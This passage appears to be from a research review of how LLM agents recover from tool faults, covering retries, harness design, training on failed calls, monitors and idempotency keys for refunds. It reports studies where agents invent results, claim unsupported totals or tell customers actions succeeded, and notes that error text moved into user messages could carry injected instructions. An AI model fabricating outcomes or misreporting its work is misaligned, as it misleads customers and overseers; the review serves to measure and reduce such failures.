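Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten runs of each of 20 tasks provide less information than 200 independent runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, they provide about as much as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 54, independent runs. Using the same tasks with and without the fault recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. With a fixed budget, adding tasks usually helps more than adding repetitions, unless the aim is to measure pass^k itself.

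### How the error reaches the model

The warning in ToolMaze changed what agents did without changing the models. Woo and colleagues changed how each error appeared in the conversation. They ran 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with a deterministic program, so that two versions of a conversation were identical up to the failure. Normally, the error stays in the tool's response. In the other versions, the program added a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", or moved the error into a note in a user message.

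One version deleted the failed call and put the note in the customer's original request. This helped most models retry, but Llama-3.1-8B then didn't stop after errors it couldn't fix. Even when the note ended with an instruction not to call any tool again, the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the error arrived in the ordinary way, in 2% after the deletion, and in 100% when the program kept the failed call and added a new message.

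Woo and colleagues therefore built the last version into the program that runs the model. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient errors, where Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 3% to 43%. It produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of 24 longer tasks. They suggest that correcting one decision may not change the final state of a long task.

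In an experiment closer to the refund case, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and wrote a file of invented results in 33% and 50%, respectively. These percentages are rough because there were only six tasks per model.

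Better information helped more than better placement. A version of the harness that was given the exact type of injected fault beat the message layer by 16.8 and 18.5 points on ToolMaze. The layer had to infer the type from the error's wording, and it gave the right guidance for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A real harness wouldn't have the injected fault type, but the people who build a refund tool usually know whether a given error can clear. They could include that in the tool's response, along with whether the call is safe to repeat. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which structured fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

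Woo and colleagues' method copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models tend to treat as having more authority than tool output. An attacker who controls the error text could put instructions in it, and the researchers didn't test for this.

### Retries in the harness

A harness can also retry a failed call before the model sees the error. For a lookup that fails once, this seems better than leaving the retry to the model, because ordinary code retries every time, waits as long as the developer specifies and uses no model calls. Several frameworks offer similar features, such as a plug-in for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model. But Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of such features in their October 2026 survey of them, so developers have to test their own.

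When the harness and the model both retry a failed call, the attempts multiply. If the harness makes three attempts for each call and the model calls the tool three times, the service receives nine requests. The extra requests can prolong an overload, and they are dangerous for refunds that aren't idempotent. The harness should therefore report to the model how many attempts it has already made.

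The injector's position determines whether a test covers the harness's automatic retries. If the injector sits between the harness and the order service and makes one call fail, the harness retries the call and the error never reaches the model. That run tests the product customers will use, but not the model's own response to the failure. To test the model, the tester can make the fault last beyond the harness's retry limit or turn the retries off.

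### Training on failed calls

Ordinary training examples of tool use mostly succeed, so they may contain few recoveries for a model to learn from. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) made more than 50,000 examples by injecting failures into recorded tool use, cutting each record off at the failure and having GPT-5 write a suitable recovery. They trained four open models on these examples. During a run, their system also compares each error with a collection of at least 55 known failures and follows the recovery stored with the closest match.

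On the project's own benchmark, the recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68% for Gemma 3 12B and from 21.83% to 79.77% for Llama 3.1 8B. The trained agents also made fewer false claims of success. Without the stored failures, recovery fell to 61.4% for Gemma and 48.6% for Llama. Training alone therefore more than doubled the original rates, but much of the improvement came from looking up answers in the stored failures.

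GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools in the test, and graded the results against guidelines on which recoveries were valid. An agent trained to recover the way GPT-5 does would score well on this test but might do less well with real tools. The strongest rival method tested, CRITIC, was an approximation that had access to the recovery instructions 70% of the time.

Reinforcement learning takes a different approach, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores. In a widely used method called GRPO, it makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each attempt with score R gets the weight

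(R − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If all the attempts fail equally badly, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, address this by turning each failed call into a new training problem. They add an error message, generally written by a second model that knows the correct call but shouldn't reveal it, and have the first model try several times to continue from there. Usually some of these attempts succeed, so the scores differ and the model can learn from them.

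On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, this training raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 20%, and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recovers from more than half of the errors on the same benchmark. The gain is much smaller than PALADIN's, but the model that wrote the training examples didn't grade the results. The training also teaches a different skill, because it starts from the model's own mistakes, such as a wrong argument, while PALADIN also covers services that time out or break.

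### Recovery from faults outside the training set

In live use, an agent will meet errors that were not in its training. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools, and they describe a separate test with errors absent from the stored collection. However, 11 of the 12 scores for the trained models on unfamiliar errors match the main results to the first decimal place, as do the untrained Llama model's scores. Two different tests are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the scores on unfamiliar errors can't count as separate evidence.

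Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of transfer to new tools. They trained on synthetic tasks and then tested on τ-bench and its successor, where their method led in most settings and gained up to 17.4 points on the shop tasks. But these are overall success rates, which don't separately measure recovery from unfamiliar faults.

The experiment by Woo and colleagues comes closer, although it involved no training. They fixed their rules for recognising errors before looking at ToolMaze, and those rules gave the right guidance for fewer than a third of its explicit errors. The method still helped, but its coverage dropped sharply when the wording was new. A system that looks up stored failures could have the same weakness.

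A company that trains its refund agent on failed calls can test whether what it learned carries over to new failures by leaving an entire class of fault, such as suspended accounts, out of training and rewording the other errors for the test. The test should also include tasks without faults and tasks where the agent should stop. An agent trained mainly on errors that clear on retry may learn to retry everything, and a test made up of similar errors would count that as an improvement.

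## How agents respond to wrong data that looks valid

An agent can often tell from an error message what to try next. When a tool instead returns half of a customer's orders, or last week's account balance, the agent gets no such prompt and has to find a contradiction itself, such as a total that doesn't match the items or a different figure from another tool. This is probably the main reason agents in ToolMaze recovered much less often from implicit faults than from explicit ones.

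Ordinary software produces such faults even when no tester injects them. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) audits a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 documents. Its search tool returned at most ten results and began its output with "Found 10 document(s)", so an agent could easily mistake the limit for the number of matches. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a harness in which a length limit truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. Among the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a production incident in which an agent mistook a stored error page for real content and wrote a confident, invented analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

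### How often agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents noticed a failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks while an injector either produced an error or slightly falsified a correct tool response, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another model then judged whether the agent's next message treated the response as a problem. Agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error and 58.8% of runs with a falsified response.

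Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool call had worked. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. The figure could also be too low, because an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

The wrong values had little effect on the stored records. After a wrong value, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other 63.3% of the time. Kraishan explains that a wrong value the agent only reads can change its report without changing the environment. A tester who compares only the records would therefore miss much of the harm, such as a customer being told the wrong balance.

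Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked at the final answers instead. They corrupted the output of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated the false content. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated them on average 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another agent and 35.5% for a program that does calculations. Repeating a search result is reasonable if the agent has no better information, so they also calculated the rates for only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. The models still replaced the right answer with the false content in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of these cases, respectively. Without the tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results.

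Stronger models did somewhat better but still made this mistake. In a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each model adopted about half of the plausible errors, and the models replaced 33% to 40% of the answers they had known with false results.

### What agents claim after a fault

A simple success rate counts both an honest "I couldn't find your order" and an invented refund status as failures, although the first is much better for the customer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford distinguish the two in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, uses real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It has nine types of fault and 30 tasks, each with another route to the right answer.

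Four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times under every fault that suited it, giving 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Two other models agreed on 94% of these grades, but on only 67% when classifying the agent's behaviour as, for example, "retry loop" or "drift". The outcomes below are percentages of runs for six of the nine faults and for all nine combined.

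| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Locked database | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
| All nine faults | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

In one run with partial results, the agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the missing rows held about a third of the revenue. The agent correctly added the rows it received, but it had no basis for claiming that they were all the rows. Repeating the call would not have helped, because this fault lasts for the whole run. The agent needed a different check, for example counting the rows with another tool.

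The 38.3% rate may understate the danger of partial data. Of the 324 planned runs, the fault never fired in 17, and in another 84 it fired but changed nothing because, for example, the response was a single row or already an error. If every fabrication came from the remaining 223 runs, where the data was damaged, the rate in those runs would be about 56%. But the published outcomes cover only runs with a planned fault, so the agents might have given some of these wrong answers even with working tools.

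The models also fabricated at considerably different rates, with DeepSeek-V4 doing so in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. A company that compared only their recovery rates would miss this difference, which matters most to its customers. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial results.

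### Why partial data leads to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues argue that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. They call this silent ingestion, and favor it over another possible explanation, that agents invent an answer as they run out of steps after many failed attempts. They counted how often agents repeated a visibly failing call when the fault was permanent.

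| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that repeated failure drives agents to invent answers, but they don't show that retrying makes an agent honest. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so most runs with partial data fall into the top row regardless of how the agent judged the data. When access was denied, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried.

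A tool returned partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

A further experiment gives better evidence that fabrication depends on the content of the response. The researchers kept the tool and the fault's position the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty but valid result and 16.0% with a refusal. For DeepSeek, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so this model often invented an answer even when the tool returned no data.

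Agents sometimes notice a problem with the data and use it anyway, so silent ingestion doesn't explain every case. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had passed on a wrong calculation. One model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the other in 96%, and they often mentioned the correct value too. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers containing false search results or calculations included a warning to the user. Better detection alone wouldn't prevent fabrications by agents that notice the problem but don't act on it.

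Letting the agent reason before it acts seems to help. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct recovery stayed at about 45%, so the added fabrications mostly replaced honest failures. However, models trained for longer reasoning are not necessarily safer. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, though the gap varied between families.

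Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. The reduction came from other faults. With partial results, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because when the data looks complete, the agent has no sign that the instruction applies.

### How the monitor checks an answer

RetryRealistic also includes a monitor, a second model that watches the agent. After the first error in a run, the monitor reviews every step and can add advice to the agent's next turn, up to five times. It looks for patterns such as repeated identical calls or a plan that no longer answers the original question. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor runs a series of checks:

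1. If the answer contains no value that a program can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved, and the monitor rejects an answer that doesn't match.
3. For other values, a program searches the tool outputs, and the monitor rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
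4. If the answer passes, the monitoring model checks whether it addresses a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, which limits the damage from a mistaken rejection. An earlier version of the check only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. The model had no way to verify the answers, so of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

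With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct recovery was 54.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, fabricating less (down 6.9 points) but giving fewer correct answers (down 5.7 points).

The monitor is expensive. It made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better model's advice rather than from the checks. The experiment didn't test Sonnet 4.6 alone on the tasks, so it is unclear whether a company would do better to use it as the agent.

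The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the revenue example, if the monitor recalculated the sum from the rows the agent received, it would also get $32,000. The answer would pass the last check too, because it addresses the right question. The step-by-step review starts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't produce one. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

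A refund agent could use the simpler parts of this design. A program can check that the refund amount in the agent's message matches the payment record, and that the record belongs to the right order. Catching missing rows requires information from outside the faulty response, such as the number of items on the order.

After a fault is detected, the agent also has to recover from it. *Outcome Monitors* describes a detector that adds a warning to a suspicious response, with details of what is wrong and a list of tools the agent could use to recover. In its tests, the improvement seemed to come from the list rather than the details.

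### Small errors are harder than large ones

*AgentCheck* tests agents with four kinds of bad data: stale values, contradictory values, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. It records a normal run, then replays the tool responses with one changed. This isolates the effect of the fault better than comparing two independent runs would, at least until the agent starts making different calls.

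One task asks for the most recent population of India. The injector replaces the current figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion and leaves the year in the response. Three of the five agent configurations presented the old figure as current, and the other two gave the newer one. Counting the three answers as failures is fair because the year alone showed that the figure was out of date.

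The developers also tried several remedies on the weakest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to all 10, but its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3. Combining all the remedies raised its passes on empty results from 1 to 7 but didn't help with stale data. Each fault has only ten scenarios, and the developers wrote the bad-data ones themselves. They advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

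A smaller experiment from 2025 compared obvious and subtle errors directly. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as converting 150 euros to dollars at a rate of 1.1. One fault replaced the tool's output with nonsense, and another changed it slightly, for instance by adding a small random amount to a number. The experiment had 225 runs, 45 for each type of fault.

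When the tool returned nonsense, the agents gave the right answer in 37 of 45 runs, typically by ignoring the tool and solving the task themselves. When the output was slightly altered, they were right in only 20 of 45. The paper's text reports 26 silent errors in the runs with slightly altered output, but the figures in its table add up to 24. The text also describes the three models as equally vulnerable, although the table shows 9 silent errors for GPT-4, 11 for the smaller GPT-4 model and 4 for o3. The models are old and the tasks are easy enough to solve without tools, so the rates have little bearing on current agents. But the newer experiments show the same pattern, and a refund that is wrong by a few dollars is more likely to go unnoticed than one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

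### Whether the agent had seen the contradiction

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SSCBench* that an agent that repeats a false value can have ignored the evidence against it only if that evidence reached the agent before it used the value. They tested five models in the shop and airline environments of τ-bench, with 1,191 faulted runs in all.

In one airline example, a customer asks the agent to change a flight. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still returns "success". The agent can detect the failure by reading the reservation, which still shows the old flight. Two runs can contain the same events in a different order.

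| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool falsely reports success | The tool falsely reports success |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent reads the unchanged reservation |
| 3 | The agent reads the unchanged reservation | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

Both agents give the customer the same false information, but only the agent in run B had evidence against it at the time. Let T_F be the moment when the false response arrives, T_E the moment when enough evidence to refute it has entered the conversation, and T_S the moment when the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or a tool call. An agent relied on the error despite contrary evidence only if

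T_E < T_S

and it then treated the false value as true. The evidence can also arrive together with the error, or even before it.

The main analysis covers 141 runs with blocked flight changes. In 101 of them, the agent adopted the error, meaning it treated the change as made. In 44 of these 101, it saw the unchanged reservation, 17 times before first using the false report and 27 times afterwards. In the other 57, it never saw the reservation's true state.

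| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the false report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the error in 72% of runs overall, but in 30% of the runs where they had the evidence in time. For most of these runs, the weakness to fix is that the agent didn't check before it answered. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and adopted the error every time. Because the agents themselves decided whether to check, He and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as proof that seeing the evidence caused the better behaviour.

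In a matched set of 115 runs, removing an interface cue to read the reservation back reduced the number of runs in which the agent did so from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 runs produced the evidence in time. The number of runs in which the agent adopted the wrong data rose from 76 to all 115. The developer of a refund agent could include a similar cue in the refund tool's response or have the harness read the order back automatically.

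An agent may see evidence of an error and still not understand it. Another fault changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound date in the same response. The agent still adopted the false date in all 149 runs. These runs are better evidence of ignored information than the flight changes, because the agent already had everything it needed to detect the error.

An agent can also stop endorsing an error after the customer has heard it. The agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, but it still did in 14 of the 17 in which the evidence came early. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, later revising the claim, and repairing its effects. If a refund agent corrects itself in its last message, the tester still has to check whether the customer's money has reached the right account.

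To apply this method, a tester has to find the step at which the agent first relied on the error, and automated judges did this poorly. Even when given a description of the injected fault and of what would refute it, a model found the correct step in only 49% of applicable runs. Human reviewers agreed on almost all the steps they located, so a company may need people to read at least a sample of the runs.

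### Faults that the agent could not have detected

An agent can't detect some faults because none of the data available to it contradicts them. If the only source for an account balance returns an hour-old figure without a timestamp, even a perfect agent would repeat it. Before counting such a run as the agent's failure, the tester should establish that the agent could have discovered the fault through a permitted sequence of calls before using the value. He et al. require a recorded example of such a sequence for every fault they include. The evidence from these calls must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty response, concern the same record and moment, be unaffected by the injector, and be enough to refute the error.

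The refund agent could meet all three of the following invented faults, which call for different conclusions.

| Fault | What could reveal it | What a wrong answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The order lists three items but gives a count of six | The count in the same response | The agent overlooked a contradiction in front of it |
| The refund tool reports success but pays nothing | A permitted lookup of the payment | The agent didn't check, or checked and ignored the result |
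| The only balance lookup returns an old figure with no date | Nothing | The tool needs to be fixed |

By this standard, the experiments above support different claims. In *AgentCheck*'s population task, the year gave the agent evidence of the error from the start. RetryRealistic gives the agent another way to reach the right answer but doesn't record whether or when the agent saw something that contradicted the partial data. Its 38.3% therefore measures how often agents passed on an error or invented something, not how often they ignored evidence.

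In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted a tool's output but left the underlying tables correct, so that the tables contained evidence of the error. In one example, the tool attaches the highest revenue, $450,000, to the wrong store. The amount is plausible, so checking its size would not expose the error, but the original rows show the right store. Across 118 tasks and three harnesses, such errors reduced success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points, even though most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows.

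When only one response was wrong, running the task again improved the results because the new run could read clean data. Some agents checked but still adopted a wrong answer when the injector kept corrupting responses, so a tester has to record both whether an agent checked and what the check returned. Evaluations of a monitor should also compare it with a plain second attempt, which the RetryRealistic experiment did not do.

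The remedy for faults that the agent can't detect is to make them visible. The archive's search tool could report that it is showing 10 of 412 matches, and a balance lookup could include when the balance was last updated. Agents respond to such information. *TurnCost* (2026) found that coding agents narrowed their query in 76.9% of next actions when a shortened result came with guidance, and in 44.0% when it didn't.

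## What happens when an action is interrupted halfway

If an agent asks the payment service to refund $54.04 for the water bottle and the request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the connection failed before or after the refund went through.

| Time | The reply gets lost | The service crashes early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent requests the refund | The agent requests the refund |
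| 1 second | The service pays $54.04 | The service crashes before paying |
| 2 seconds | The connection drops before the reply arrives | No reply is on its way |
| 30 seconds | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees the same timeout |

The agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it cannot tell from the timeout which response is right.

| Next step | If the money went out | If it didn't |
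|---|---|---|
| Retry | The customer gets $108.08 | The customer gets $54.04 |
| Assume success | The customer gets $54.04 | The customer gets nothing, but the agent tells her the money is coming |
| Stop and report a failure | The customer gets $54.04, and a colleague who believes the report may pay her again | The customer gets nothing, and the report is correct |

The agent could truthfully report that the outcome is unknown, but then somebody else has to find out. A third possibility is that the request is still waiting in a queue. If the agent then looks up the order, finds no refund and sends a second request, the service carries out both.

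### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) used Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services that logs every effect, to measure how often agents repeat an interrupted action. When the reply got lost, six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the strong models repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early and found nothing.

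The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. The agent sees no error in that case, so it has no reason to check anything.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models under four hazards, including a write that returns a server error without showing whether it took effect. This hazard made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed, more than any of the other three did.

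### An identifier for each request

The harness can attach an identifier, usually called an idempotency key, to each intended refund and send the same key with every attempt. The key lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, but the service must still act on it to prevent a second refund.

An idempotency key has to stay the same across attempts. In the Limbo runs where every service accepted keys and the original request arrived late, agents retried with the original key 432 times without creating a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both repeated the action.

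*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models the valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family always chose correctly. The experiment used only four tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Still, it seems safer to let ordinary code manage the keys.

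*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), for example, computes the key from selected parameters of the call. If a customer returns two identical bottles on the same day, a key made from the order number and the amount would block the second refund, even though it is legitimate. Including the return number in the key would avoid this.

### A service that recognises repeats

The payment service has to store the key in the same database transaction as the payment, so that it saves either both or neither. In the design from *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a duplicate request that arrives while the first is still running has to wait. It then gets the original receipt if the first request succeeded, or can go ahead if the first failed. A request that reuses the key with different contents gets an error.

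This works in all three cases because the agent can keep sending the request until it gets an answer. When Li made every write in Limbo accept a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models.

But services don't keep keys forever. *Agent-First Tool API* keeps them for 24 hours by default, so an agent that resumes a refund after a weekend could pay it again. Many tools may not accept keys at all. MCP lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this is an unenforced hint with no field for a key. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers. One publisher supplied 45% of them, all with the same four hints filled in. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints of any kind. Some of these may still handle repeats safely, but they have no hint that would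 tell an agent so.

Recognising repeated requests also doesn't help if nobody sends the request again. If the harness crashes and loses its record of the refund, the customer may never receive the money.

### A record of unfinished actions

To survive a crash, the harness writes the intended refund and its key to disk before it calls the service, and marks the entry complete when the reply arrives. After a restart, it reads the key to use from the unfinished entry. The entry doesn't show whether the refund went out, because a crash just before the refund leaves the same entry as a crash just after it.

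### Checking what happened

Reconciliation fills this gap by querying the payment service about the refund. Looking it up by key is the most reliable method, because a search for any payment of $54.04 might find an older one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports significantly fewer duplicates in every tested setting when a program made this check before allowing a retry.

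If the lookup finds the refund, the agent doesn't need to retry. If it finds nothing, the request may have failed or may still be on its way. Li proves that, without keys, checking can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes when the first request has failed. It must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent sees the same things during those ten minutes, so it still sends a second request, and the service pays twice. An agent can avoid this only by sometimes leaving the refund unfinished.

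Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known. Let t₀ be the time of the timeout, Δ the longest time a request can remain in progress after it, and λ the time before a new payment shows up in a lookup. The agent can safely check at

t₀ + Δ + λ

and retry if it finds nothing. In Limbo, with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right, while one that waited 60 seconds got 43%. With delays anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys that the harness attached automatically got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

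An unreliable lookup can cause more duplicate actions than having no lookup. The strong models repeated 28% to 31% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, compared with 13% of actions that they couldn't look up. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer. GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often when it was told that a program would verify before any identical retry, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

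Reconciliation can also go wrong when two processes do it at once. In one case in *TrustBound* (2026), the first process read that a payment was still open and then paused. The second recorded the final outcome, which the first then overwrote with the outdated status. The record needs a rule that stops older information from replacing newer.

### Undoing a step

Sometimes the agent has to reverse a step that took effect, for example by recovering a duplicate refund. Engineers call this a compensating action. It is a new action with its own risks, including timing out.

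Before undoing a step, the agent has to know that the step happened. If it charges a customer $54.04 to reverse a refund that never went out, she loses money. Trofimov and Novikov call undoing a step without this knowledge an orphaned compensation, and count it as an error even when the step did happen. The risk disappears if the payment service checks for the original refund and reverses it only if it exists.

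Some effects cannot be fully undone. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email, but the customer may already have acted on the first message. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

### Problems that need no lost reply

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which an agent's actions can leave the outside world in the wrong state. Three arise when the agent doesn't know an action's outcome: repeating the action, assuming that it happened, and undoing it on a guess. The other five can occur even when every call returns a clear answer. In their main example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

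| Problem | Example | How a tester could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An abandoned task leaves something behind | The flight stays booked | Make a later step impossible after the first booking |
| An action comes before the decision is final | A job offer goes out, and a manager then refuses approval | Delay the approval, then refuse it |
| A step relies on another that the agent later withdraws | Invitations name a meeting room that the agent has released | Cancel the reservation after the agent has read it |
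| Two agents change the same thing | Two coding agents publish incompatible versions of a file | Run both from the same starting version |
| An outsider reacts before the agent undoes the action | A supplier starts work on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Have a simulated supplier respond at once |

The paper gives definitions and examples but no experiments with agents, so it doesn't show how common these problems are, and the tests in the last column are only suggestions. The first two problems seem the most relevant to the refund agent. The agent could tell the customer that her refund is approved before a required check has finished, or stop halfway with the return recorded but no money paid.

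### Xu's test of the safeguards

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested several of these remedies together and then with some removed. Xu recorded 96 responses from two models to 24 constructed cases and replayed them in every version of the harness. No model ran during the trials, so the experiment tested the software around the model rather than the model's decisions. The actions added alerts, updated tickets or changed the status of a case in a small database, and Xu used a separate log to count the effects.

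Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an effect, lost replies, repeated requests and failed writes to the harness's records. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The full harness had an authorisation check, a durable record of actions, keys that the database enforced, reconciliation and a tamper-evident log. Three simpler versions had no protection against repeats and no way to recover. The counts below were the same on both platforms.

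| Result | Full harness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after a crash or a repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Unclear outcome after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Effects that the harness had not recorded as finished | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the record of actions |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the record of actions |

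The version without reconciliation also had no repeated effects in the 200 pairs. Its keys prevented duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes the harness couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The paper's title refers to this distinction. The last two rows are harder to interpret because Xu removed four related features at once and can't tell which of them mattered.

Fixed code with replayed inputs tends to do the same thing every time, so 100 of 100 shows that this design can't resolve the case. The counts don't estimate how often such failures occur in practice, and the number of repeats depends on the mix of actions. Xu ran a supplement after seeing the first results, because the original trials with lost or delayed replies lacked proof that the fault had fired. In the supplement, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but no status changes, because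 the database refused to make the same change again. They had 66 repeats in 100 trials, while the full harness had none.

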